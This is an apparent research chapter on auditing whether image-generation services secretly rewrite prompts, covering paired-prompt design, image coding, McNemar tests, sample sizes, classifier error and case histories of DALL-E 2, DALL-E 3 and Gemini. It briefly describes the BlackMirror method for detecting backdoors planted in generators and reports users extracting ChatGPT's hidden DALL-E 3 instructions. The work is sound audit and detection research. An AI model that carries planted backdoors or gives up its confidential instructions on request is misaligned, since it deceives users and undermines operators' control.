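If users can't turn the rewriter off, variation among images from the same prompt and seed is weaker evidence of rewriting. The company may ignore the seed, send requests to several versions of the generator, or use a model that plans each picture differently. If the same few images kept recurring, that would suggest a rule that chooses among a few additions to the prompt, though a service that alternated between two generators would produce the same pattern.

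Published weights would help here as well. Karvonen and colleagues designed a check for language models in which an outsider runs the same model with the same seed and compares the outputs. In their tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. A provider that follows the seed has almost no freedom to change its output, whereas many different systems could pass a test that compares only distributions.

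If a service runs an open model, accepts a seed and discloses its settings, an auditor could similarly generate the expected image from the typed prompt and check whether the service returns it. A close match would be strong evidence that the prompt arrived unchanged, since two different texts are very unlikely to produce the same image in every detail. No other test so far can show that a service did not rewrite a particular prompt. OpenAI's and Google's current image models offer neither a way to turn rewriting off nor a seed that reproduces an image, so an auditor must compare large numbers of images instead.

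## Measuring the images and testing the difference

An auditor comparing many images first has to record what each one shows, then test whether the two sides of a pair differ by more than chance would produce. This is difficult, partly because people and programs misread images and partly because the people shown in them aren't real.

### Turning an image into data

Before building an auditing tool, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026, *Vipera*) interviewed five people who had audited AI systems. The auditors' most common method was "just looking at the images", usually about ten at a time. Ten images are enough to notice that every firefighter is a man, but an audit may have to distinguish a share of 50% from one of 60%, which requires coding hundreds of images consistently.

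One option is to have several coders separately answer the same written question about every image, such as whether the main person looks like a woman. The coders shouldn't know which prompt an image came from, since someone who expects a rewriter to add women may see more of them.

Human coding is slow and expensive, so many recent studies use software instead. A classifier sorts images into fixed categories. CLIP can score how well an image fits a phrase, so it can serve as a classifier. A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words.

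In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several programs on 1,000 generated images that ten trained annotators had labelled. InternVL, an open vision-language model, performed best, and they then trained it further on 195,028 images from a face dataset.

| Coder | Sex correct | Race correct | Age correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
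| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after further training | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

A program can be excellent at coding one trait and nearly useless for another, so an auditor has to check each trait separately. The check should also use images like those in the audit. The perfect scores for sex come from a test set spread across races, sexes and age groups, and a firefighter behind a mask would probably be harder to code. One auditor whom Huang, Eslami and colleagues interviewed said AI coding worked only about 90% of the time.

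An auditor who uses fixed questions finds only what they thought to ask about. For example, a question about gender would not reveal that a rewriter had added a book or a shopping cart. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a program to list everything it can recognize in each image, then compares the lists between prompts. In one test, about 60% of images of people jogging showed a woman, while about 80% of images of people running showed a man.

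*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also compares the list with the prompt, in order to find backdoors. These are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a generator so that certain words make it draw something else. A vision-language model lists the objects in an image several times, and the method keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. It treats any of these objects that isn't in the prompt as suspicious. It then removes some of the other objects from the prompt, generates new images, and checks whether the suspicious object is still there. An object that keeps appearing suggests a backdoor, while one that disappears was probably an accident.

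An auditor could use the same steps to look for objects that a rewriter regularly adds. But an object can also keep appearing because the generator associates it with the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who tested open models rather than a service with a hidden rewriter, found a wheelchair in nearly every image of "a person with a disability". A list of unrequested objects is therefore useful for choosing further pairs, but it is weak evidence of rewriting.

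### Coding the gender and race of people who don't exist

Unlike a real person in a photograph, a generated firefighter has no gender or race, so a coder's label can be right or wrong only about how the picture looks to other people. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) avoided labelling anyone because of this problem.

The researchers first made 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, such as "woman" and "Hispanic". A program grouped similar images into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated images of people in 146 professions and assigned each one to a cluster. This let them describe a cluster by the prompts behind it without deciding the gender or ethnicity of anyone pictured. About 40% of the images of professions fell into one cluster, whose original images came mainly from prompts describing white men.

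The drawback of this method for an audit is that a cluster can reflect several visual features at once. An image might move to another cluster because a rewriter changed the lighting, even if the person looks the same. Luccioni and colleagues also pointed out that they couldn't control for changes OpenAI might make to prompts for DALL-E 2, one of the three systems they tested. Their DALL-E 2 results therefore describe the whole service, including any rewriter.

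Many later studies do assign labels, but treat them as perceptions. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three annotators watched each video and said first whether it showed a recognizable person, then which gender and race they perceived. They could answer "Other" or "Can't answer", and the majority answer was used. Perceived labels are enough for an audit of rewriting, which makes no claim about anyone's identity and only needs coders to apply the labels in the same way to both sides of a pair.

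Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. They wrote 1,831 sets of three matched prompts. In one set, the first prompt asks for a person sprinting on a track, the second for a Black person doing so, and the third for a white person doing so. A vision-language model then chooses which of two descriptions fits each image, or neither. The researchers randomize the order of the descriptions in case the model favors whichever comes first.

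Two models coded the same images from Qwen-Image, an open generator. For prompts that left the trait open, Qwen3-VL found the stereotyped trait in 52.5% of images and its opposite in 5.4%. GPT-5.4's figures were lower, at 37.0% and 3.5%, mostly because it answered "neither" more often. The two coders directly contradicted each other on only 0.8% of images, yet their figures for the stereotyped trait were 15.5 points apart. An auditor who used one coder for the first prompt in a pair and the other for the second could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the prompt.

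Dai and colleagues also checked which traits a coder can recover from an image. If a prompt names a trait and the coder can't find it, either the generator didn't draw it or the coder couldn't see it. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, the coder found the named trait for both explicit prompts in a set at most 12% of the time. A count of zero for such a trait is therefore very weak evidence about whether a rewriter added it.

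Studies handle unclear images differently. Luo and colleagues discard an image if the program repeatedly fails to identify the person. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* replaces any image on which three annotators disagree or are unsure, generating new ones until all three agree. This gives clean labels, but in an audit it can create a difference between the two sets of images being compared.

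Suppose two prompts each produce 50 images of women and 50 of men. Every person in the first set is easy to see, but in the second set, helmets and smoke hide 20 of the women and 5 of the men. If the auditor drops those 25 images, women make up 30 of the remaining 75, or 40%, and the prompts appear to differ by 10 percentage points. It is safer to keep the unclear images and calculate the share of women twice, counting the hidden people first as all men, which gives 30%, and then as all women, which gives 55%. That range includes the 50% from the first prompt, so the auditor can't tell from these images whether the prompts differ.

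### Testing the difference within pairs

Once every image has a label, the auditor can use the comparison from the hiring audits. Suppose the auditor sends 200 prompt pairs and gets these results (the numbers are again invented).

| | Second image shows a woman | Second image doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First image shows a woman | 54 | 46 |
| First image doesn't | 22 | 78 |

The first prompt produces women in 100 images and the second in 76, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 68 discordant pairs, of which 46 show women only under the first prompt and 22 only under the second.

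If the two prompts were equally likely to produce a woman, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The question is then how often 68 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 46 to 22. McNemar's test answers it with the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (46 − 22)² / (46 + 22) = 576 / 68 = 8.5,

where b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction. When there is no real difference, chance produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 8.5 is fairly strong evidence that the prompts differ.

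The exact version of the test skips the approximation and adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly:

p = 2 × Σ C(68, k) / 2⁶⁸, for k from 46 to 68,

where C(68, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 68 tosses. The result is about 0.005, or one chance in 200. The exact version matters most when there are few discordant pairs. OpenAI used it in its September 2026 system card to compare ChatGPT Images 2.5 with the previous version on the same hostile prompts.

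The hiring studies show how the test works on real data. Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) lists the results of older audits in which pairs of testers applied for jobs in person. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 46 of 241 audits, and only the Black tester in 14. The statistic is 32² / 60 = 17.1. In Chicago the split was 19 to 9 in 197 audits, which gives 10² / 28 = 3.6, just short of the usual threshold. Heckman thought these figures suggested only a slight preference for white applicants, since employers treated both testers alike in most audits. A difference can be small even when a low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for it.

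The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, and an image service can easily break that assumption. If an auditor asked Venice for four images at a time, the images would share one revised prompt, so all four would probably show women if the rewriter had added "female". In the worst case, the 200 pairs would carry no more information than 50 independent pairs, and the statistic would shrink from 8.5 to 2.1. The simplest precaution is to request one image at a time.

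### How many pairs an audit needs

An audit that is too small will usually miss a real difference. The chance of detecting a difference of a given size is the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, worked out power and sample sizes for McNemar's test using an audit of how employers treat people with arrest records. The calculation is more complicated than for two separate samples because it depends on how often the two halves of a pair give different results.

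Let g be the gap and D the share of pairs that are discordant. For 80% power and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the number of pairs is approximately

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²)]² / g².

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference between 50% women and 60% women. If the two images in a pair have nothing in common except the prompt, the share of discordant pairs is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50%, and the formula gives about 390 pairs. Comparing two separate samples would require about the same number of images from each prompt, because pairing unrelated images adds no information.

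Pairing helps when the two images would otherwise have been alike. If both start from the same seed, they may show much the same scene, and the person shown may differ only because of the wording. If sharing a seed cut the share of discordant pairs to 20%, the auditor would need about 155 pairs instead of 390.

That saving is available only where a seed works, which rules out OpenAI's and Google's current models. A rewriter that writes a new paragraph for each request would also spoil it. An auditor should run a small pilot to measure how often pairs disagree before relying on the smaller number.

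Effect size matters far more than pairing. For the firefighter rule described earlier, the approximate numbers for independent images are as follows.

| What the rewriter does | Share of women without and with it | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a gender to every prompt | 10% and 50% | 22 |
| Adds a gender to every prompt, but the generator draws a woman for only 54% of "female" prompts | 10% and 27% | 83 |
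| Adds a gender to one prompt in ten | 10% and 14% | 1,040 |

The middle row is included because generators don't always draw what the text describes. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation", and it drew a man in every image they sampled. Across all the traits they tested, requests that went against the model's strongest stereotypes succeeded only 54% of the time. So a rewriter can add a word to every prompt and still change relatively few pictures.

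An auditor who wants to test several words or phrases can use fewer images by testing them together. To test "Asian" and "at dusk", for example, the auditor could use four prompts: one with neither phrase, one with only "Asian", one with only "at dusk", and one with both. Every image counts toward both comparisons, and the auditor can also see whether one phrase changes the effect of the other. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives a method for choosing the sample size for such designs.

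### When the coder makes mistakes

Random coding mistakes usually make a difference look smaller. Two numbers describe a coder's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of women whom the coder labels as women, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom the coder correctly leaves out. If p is the true share of women, then

measured share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a true 50% still measures as 50%, because the mistakes in each direction cancel. A true 60% measures as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points, so if the images are independent, the auditor needs about 610 pairs instead of 390.

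The coder's mistakes do more damage when pairing has made most pairs match, because they turn matching pairs into discordant ones. With a shared seed, only 20% of pairs were truly discordant. If the mistakes on the two images are independent, the measured share rises to about 31%, and the auditor needs about 375 pairs instead of 155. In practice, a coder may misread two nearly identical images in the same way, which would do less harm.

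The problem remains even when a classifier is highly accurate. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, then compared those labels with the output of several classifiers. For one of the generators, a classifier that was about 97% accurate on gender still gave a share that was off by 4.98% of its true value. The improvements reported for some published methods of making generators fairer were smaller than that error.

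For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of women and 99% of men, for an average of 97%. If 60% of the images show women, the classifier will report 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 57.4%. This figure is too low because the classifier mislabels more women as men (3% of all images) than men as women (0.4%).

An auditor who knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

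p = (measured share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the earlier example, (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives 60% again. Teo and colleagues based their correction on the same model of classifier error, and it reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62%. The correction removes the bias, but the test still needs more images because dividing by 0.8 enlarges the random variation along with the gap.

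The problem is more serious when **the coder's error rates differ between the two sides of a pair**. Suppose "a photo of a firefighter" and "a photo of a firefighter at dusk" both produce 50% women. In the daylight images, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for women are both 95%, so the measured share is 50%. In the dark images, its sensitivity drops to 80% while its specificity stays at 95%. The measured share is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%, and the prompts appear to differ by 7.5 points.

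If the classifier's accuracy differs between the two prompts, it can produce a false difference. Collecting more images makes this worse, because the false difference stays the same size while its p-value shrinks. The auditor should instead have people label a random sample of images from each prompt, estimate the classifier's accuracy separately for each, and use those estimates to correct each prompt's measured share.

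### When the spread changes instead of the average

Even perfect labels can mislead when the outcome is only yes or no. Heckman and Siegelman raised this problem for hiring audits in 1993. Suppose an employer interviews anyone whose ability appears to be above a cut-off. A résumé shows part of that ability, and the employer guesses the rest. The guesses have the same average for two groups of applicants but vary more for one group.

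If apparent ability follows a normal, bell-shaped curve, with the standard deviations Heckman used (1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second), the shares who get an interview are as follows.

| | Spread of 1 | Spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off one unit above the average | 16% | 25% |
| Cut-off one unit below the average | 84% | 75% |

The employer applies the same cut-off to everyone and thinks equally well of both groups on average. In an audit with weak résumés, the employer still appears to favor the second group, because when most applicants fall below the cut-off, that group's wider spread puts more of its members above it. An audit with strong résumés shows the opposite, because when most applicants would pass, the wider spread puts more of that group below the cut-off. Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

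In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2012) proposed a correction in which researchers send both weak and strong résumés and compare how much the stronger résumé helps each group. In the table, a stronger résumé raises the first group from 16% to 84%. On a normal curve, that is a move of 2 standard deviations, from 1 below the cut-off to 1 above it. The second group goes from 25% to 75%, a move of 1.33, from 0.67 below to 0.67 above. Dividing 2 by 1.33 shows that the second group's spread is 1.5 times the first's. After allowing for that ratio, the researchers find no difference between the groups and correctly conclude that the employer didn't discriminate.

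This works only if the stronger résumé adds the same amount of apparent ability in both groups and the normal curve is a reasonable description. Researchers can partly test the first assumption by varying several credentials, since each should give the same ratio if the assumption holds.

When Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, the evidence of discrimination became stronger. The simple gap was about 3 percentage points. After the correction, the part due to employers valuing Black applicants less was between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the version of the analysis. A wider spread for Black applicants had hidden some of it. However, these estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of around 4 points, compared with less than 1 point for the simple gap.

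In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) then applied the correction to all ten earlier studies they could find with suitable data. The findings of discrimination in housing held up. In the labor market, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of these changes may reflect the method's imprecision rather than an absence of discrimination.

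For images, the critique becomes important when an auditor tries to explain why two routes give different pictures. An auditor who asks only whether the pictures differ can ignore it, because 16% and 25% are different whatever the reason.

Suppose a generator draws a woman whenever the cues in the text, plus some random noise, exceed a cut-off. Suppose also that a rewriter adds random details about clothing, weather and background to every prompt but never mentions gender. These details make the cues vary more without favoring either sex. With the numbers from the table, the share of women would rise from 16% to 25% among firefighters and fall from 84% to 75% among nurses. An auditor could easily mistake this shift for the effect of a rule that balances gender.

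The auditor could adapt Neumark's idea by using occupations in place of weak and strong résumés. If the rewriter only adds scenery, the gap between nurses and firefighters in the share of images showing women should shrink but remain large. If it states a gender in every prompt, choosing each equally often, both shares should be close to 50%. If it states a gender in only some prompts, the gap would fall in between and would be hard to distinguish from the effect of added scenery.

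The correction is also less convincing here than in hiring. It assumes that the word "nurse" has the same effect on both sides of the comparison, but a rewriter may replace the word with a paragraph about a nurse.

The problem largely disappears for traits measured on a scale. Neumark notes that audits of prices, such as quotes for car repairs, are simpler to interpret than audits of hiring. An auditor can measure each image's brightness or count the people in it, then compare the averages and the spreads separately. A rewriter that adds "warm evening light" to every prompt would change the average color, while one that picks the time of day at random would mainly change the spread.

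### Testing many traits at once

A vision-language model can code 40 traits almost as easily as one, and an auditor who doesn't know what a rewriter adds has a good reason to look at all of them. But each test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. If the service treats both prompts alike and the 40 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

Traits in an image are rarely independent, since a picture with a fire engine is also likely to include a helmet. This usually lowers the chance of a false alarm below 87%, but false alarms then tend to occur together, which can look like confirmation.

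OpenAI's system card, for example, compares two new models with the old one on three outcomes in each of nine policy areas, for a total of 54 tests, and notes that it did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Eight of the differences are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce at most about three on average, so some of them are probably real. But the eight results are not independent. They form four pairs, because the three outcomes in each area add up to 100%, so when the share of safe images rises, the share of blocked images usually falls.

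The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 traits, only a p-value below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 counts as significant. The gap of 12 points among 200 pairs, with a p-value of about 0.005, would be good evidence if the auditor had planned to count only women, but it would not pass if it were the strongest of 40 results.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. Kline and colleagues took a similar approach to identify discriminating companies. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by 40. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as findings. A p-value of 0.005 is within the limit for fifth place, 0.00625, but over the limit for first place, 0.00125.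 *Audits as Evidence* (2019) connects this kind of method to hiring audits by treating an audit as many small experiments, one for each job. An image audit with many prompt pairs has a similar structure.

The simplest solution is to collect two sets of images. The auditor can search the first set freely, with an open list of objects and no correction, and choose the one or two most promising traits. They then write down the prediction and test it on the second set. This costs more, but images are cheap, and a false alarm from the first set has only a 5% chance of passing the second test.

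Testing many prompt pairs or checking the results repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. An auditor who tries 40 prompt pairs and reports the most striking one has run 40 tests, even if every test was about gender. The same problem arises if the auditor checks the p-value after every 20 images and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05. Fixing the number of images in advance avoids this repeated checking.

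## What known cases of rewriting show about the method

In a few cases, outsiders suspected that an image service was changing prompts and later learned, at least partly, what it was doing. No one seems to have run a paired audit at the time, but the cases show what kind of evidence exposed the rewriting and allow a rough check on what such an audit would have found.

### The signs in DALL-E 2

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked or mention changing prompts.

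The same day, a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that it returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to the end of some prompts. New Scientist reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His unfinished request for a person with a sign produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", and his request for a stick figure in pixel art produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

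An OpenAI spokesperson then told the magazine that the service modified "underspecified" prompts. If a prompt described a generic person, the service added a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population.

The proof therefore came from leaked words and an admission. Offert and Phan point out that a user who compared images from before and after July 18 would have seen a more even mix of people. But that user would probably have assumed, wrongly, that OpenAI had improved how it sampled images or had retrained the model.

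Because OpenAI had announced the trigger, a trigger pair such as "a CEO" and "an Asian CEO" could have provided evidence of a rule triggered by missing words rather than retraining. By the earlier calculation, about two dozen pairs might have been enough. The test would have required only an OpenAI account, but accounts were limited at the time, and the company declined to give New Scientist one for testing.

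Matched pairs could also have shown how often the service added words. The published examples are poor evidence of this, because people presumably shared the striking signs and not the dull ones. The examples also can't be used to test the spokesperson's account of the weights. About three-fifths of the world's population lives in Asia, so a rule weighted by world population should usually have added an Asian background. A few hundred images of "a person" would have been enough for a rough check of that account.

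No one seems to have published a control for the sign test, which would be a matching set of signs from prompts that already named a race and gender. The lack of a control hardly mattered because the words on the signs were so odd.

### DALL-E 3's changing instructions

OpenAI announced from the start that DALL-E 3 would work from rewritten prompts. In the October 2023 system card, OpenAI said that ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts, partly to add detail and partly to enforce the company's policies. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, so "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "a political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and it described branded objects in generic terms. To counter the generator's tendency to draw young white women, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people when a prompt didn't specify their traits.

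OpenAI scored several versions of this rewriter on how closely they followed the behavior the company wanted. ChatGPT's original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because a second step would have added delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but they suggest that the rewriter often departed from its rule, so even an auditor who had guessed the rule exactly should have expected many exceptions.

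Users soon got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed one version. ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, which suggests that it hadn't made the text up, but OpenAI had not confirmed the text. The instructions required ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of each person, and to use the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three.

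In December 2023, Derek Leben extracted another version of the rule, which he and Conitzer describe on an Oxford University blog about AI ethics. This version required every descent to have an equal probability and barred ChatGPT from using the word "diverse". A month later, Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the whole rule. He and Leben say the removal had obvious effects on images of basketball players and scientists.

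ChatGPT's instructions called for both descent and gender, so it should have added a gender to both "a firefighter" and "an Asian firefighter". Comparing the results of those two prompts would therefore probably not have revealed this rule.

The rule's equal probabilities would have been a better clue. The rule listed Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples of descents. If only those six were used, each label would go to one person in six, and a third of the people would be white because the list includes both "Caucasian" and "White". Without such a rule, the mix of descents in a generator's images varies by occupation. If scientists, nurses and basketball players had all shown the same proportions, an auditor would have had good reason to suspect a written rule. A generator retrained for balance could also produce similar proportions across occupations,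 though probably less exactly.

The rewriter's mistakes would also have helped an auditor detect it. In one example from the system card, a revised prompt describes a palace built of golden potatoes, with "tiny potato kings" standing outside. Among the potato citizens are a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles. A generator would probably not add these two people unless told to, which supports the earlier suggestion of looking for people in images where the user requested none.

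### "A group of rich people"

The closest thing to a prompt pair from this period is a small test at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tried several prompts on DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and examined both the images and the revised prompts.

| Prompt | Images | What they showed | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
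| "a group of rich people" | 20 | Some diversity in slightly fewer than half | The printed example begins "A diverse group" |
| "rich people" | 10 | A general lack of diversity | No mention of diversity |
| "a successful person" | 20 | Apparently a young white man every time | No mention of ethnicity, gender or age in any of the 20 |

Baum and Villasenor concluded that the words "a group of" seemed to switch on a diversity filter. The images alone are weak evidence for this. They give no exact counts, but suppose that 9 of the 20 images in the first set showed some diversity and none of the 10 in the second did. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two small separate samples, then gives a p-value of about 0.013. If one of the 10 had shown some diversity, the p-value would have been about 0.10.

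Even a clear gap would not have proved that rewriting was the cause, since a generator may have learned to associate the word "group" with stock photographs of mixed teams. The revised prompts make the case convincing, but Baum and Villasenor don't report how many of the 20 revised prompts for the first wording asked for diversity. The revised prompts for the less diverse images may have lacked the word "diverse", or they may have included it without it affecting the images.

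Conitzer had found the diversity rule gone in January, two months before this test began, yet ChatGPT was still writing "diverse" during the test. The word may have come from a tendency left by training, or from another instruction that nobody had extracted. An auditor who designed pairs around the leaked December rule would have been testing a rule that no longer existed.

The prompt "a successful person" worked as a control. An auditor who saw 20 young white men in a row, but not the revised prompts, could easily have suspected the service of adding "white" and "male" to the prompt. ChatGPT had added neither, so those traits must have come from the image generator.

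The rewriter may still have made the generator more likely to depict men, even without naming a gender. The revised prompt that Baum and Villasenor call typical adds a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a view of the city. To measure the effect of these details, the auditor would have to send "a successful person" to the same generator unrevised, which DALL-E 3's default rewriting made difficult even for developers.

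### The same request in several languages

Shortly after DALL-E 3 came out, the AI researcher Yennie Jun compared how it handled the same request in different languages (*Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*). Jun asked for an image of a man, a woman or a person in English, Korean, Mandarin, Burmese, Armenian and Zulu, and generated 20 images for each prompt in each language, 360 in total. ChatGPT's web app wasn't open with users about rewriting their prompts, but it saved each image under a filename made from the revised prompt.

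Every revised prompt was in English, but the language of the original request still affected what the revised prompt described. Revised prompts mentioned an African person more than 50% of the time when the request was in Zulu, compared with about 20% when it was in English. They often mentioned a Burmese person when the request was in Burmese, but never a Korean person when it was in Korean. When the prompt asked only for "a person", ChatGPT added a gender 75% of the time.

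With 60 revised prompts per language, the gap between Zulu and English is larger than chance would normally produce. However, the usual calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so it doesn't quite apply here. ChatGPT wrote them four at a time, and the instructions that The Decoder published required it to make the four as diverse as possible.

Without the filenames, language pairs would have been a poor test for rewriting. Jun also tried "an image of a person" on Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL. Prompts in languages other than English often produced landscapes, and the Armenian one produced what looked like carpet patterns in Stable Diffusion XL. A generator's poor handling of a language can evidently change the images more than rewriting does. An auditor who found more African people in DALL-E 3's images for Zulu prompts couldn't have told whether the cause was added words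 or the generator's associations with Zulu.

If anything, the similarity of results across languages was the better hint. DALL-E 3 drew people when prompted in any of the six languages, and the two rivals couldn't, which made a hidden translation step more plausible. The same result would be much weaker evidence today if the generator itself had learned the languages.

### Gemini and the word "tuning"

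In February 2024, a widely shared post on X included images Gemini had generated for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), the images showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothing. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating people, but it has never fully explained what happened.

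Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's work on ethical AI, gave the newspaper two possible explanations. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, or it might have been generating more images than it displayed and putting those of people with darker skin first. Only the first would be prompt rewriting. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

Ranking can have a large effect. Suppose 20% of a generator's images show someone with darker skin, and the service draws 10 images and displays the four with the darkest skin. On average, 49% of the displayed images will show someone with darker skin. A rewriter that added a suitable word to 36% of prompts would produce about the same share (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.20 ≈ 0.49).

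Ranking explains the Founding Father images less well, because a service can promote only images the generator has already drawn. If 1% of the generator's Founding Fathers were not white, a batch of 10 would include four who were not white only about twice in a million requests. The service would have had to draw hundreds of candidates to find four. Added words or a retrained generator are much likelier explanations, though the images alone aren't enough to tell which of those two it was.

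Google's own account doesn't establish whether Gemini rewrote prompts either. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote that the company's "tuning" to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that clearly shouldn't show one. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designs image generation "to reflect our global user base" (Fortune, 2024). Neither of them mentioned changing users' prompts.

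Google's use of "tuning" is compatible with prompt rewriting, although the word often means further training of a model. OpenAI used it for editing ChatGPT's written instructions when it described DALL-E 3's rewriter.

Journalists reported prompt rewriting in Gemini with more certainty than their evidence supported. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) presents the hidden prompts as fact in its headline, but its text says only that Gemini "seems to" insert diversity terms. It relied partly on someone on X who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process, and a chatbot can invent an account of its own workings. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated as fact that Gemini rewrote prompts, but none of the Google statements it quoted confirmed this. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast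 with Demis Hassabis* reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave only a generic answer when asked about the images, saying that the product should do what the user wants.

Some users said online that the sign trick also worked on Gemini. Google documented a rewriter that was on by default in later Imagen models for developers, but the Gemini app was a different product and used Imagen 2. Rewriting is the most likely explanation based on this evidence, but Google does not appear to have confirmed it, and any words it added remain unknown.

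It is also unclear how often Gemini's images went wrong. The critics had chosen their examples because they were striking. Before the shutdown, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people every time. That would be surprising if a rule had added ethnic terms to every open-ended request.

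Nobody measured how often Gemini drew unexpected people, or whether naming a race in the prompt changed the rate. A paired audit could have done both with a list of prompts fixed in advance. The list would have needed prompts for historical figures and for people in ordinary jobs, plus some for pictures without people as placebos.

The audit would still not have distinguished a rewriter from a retrained Imagen 2 unless the auditor also had access to the same model outside Gemini. The auditor would also have had to work quickly, because Google had launched the feature only about three weeks before Raghavan's explanation. Once Google turned off the generation of images of people, an auditor could study only those that someone had already saved.

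### Audits of revised prompts in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have had better access because some companies return the revised prompts to developers. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined OpenAI's revised prompts for images of people from different countries doing everyday activities. The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46% of the revised prompts about cooking, although the original prompts didn't include it.

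In the largest study, *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (September 2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday things, such as "a living room", and a version of each for 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian.

To measure how much a place changed the revised prompt, they used a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If a is the list for the revised prompt without a place and b is the list for the one with a place, the score is

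1 − cos(a, b),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as their meanings diverge. Prompts about the United States scored lowest, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the service. Prompts in Finnish about Finland scored as high as 0.47.

Some difference is reasonable, since a living room in Finland may well look different, but the added vocabulary is harder to defend. The rewriters added snow, pine and birch to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics, and added chalets and fondue to prompts about Switzerland. For the Swiss and Nordic versions, 77% to 96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, whatever the topic.

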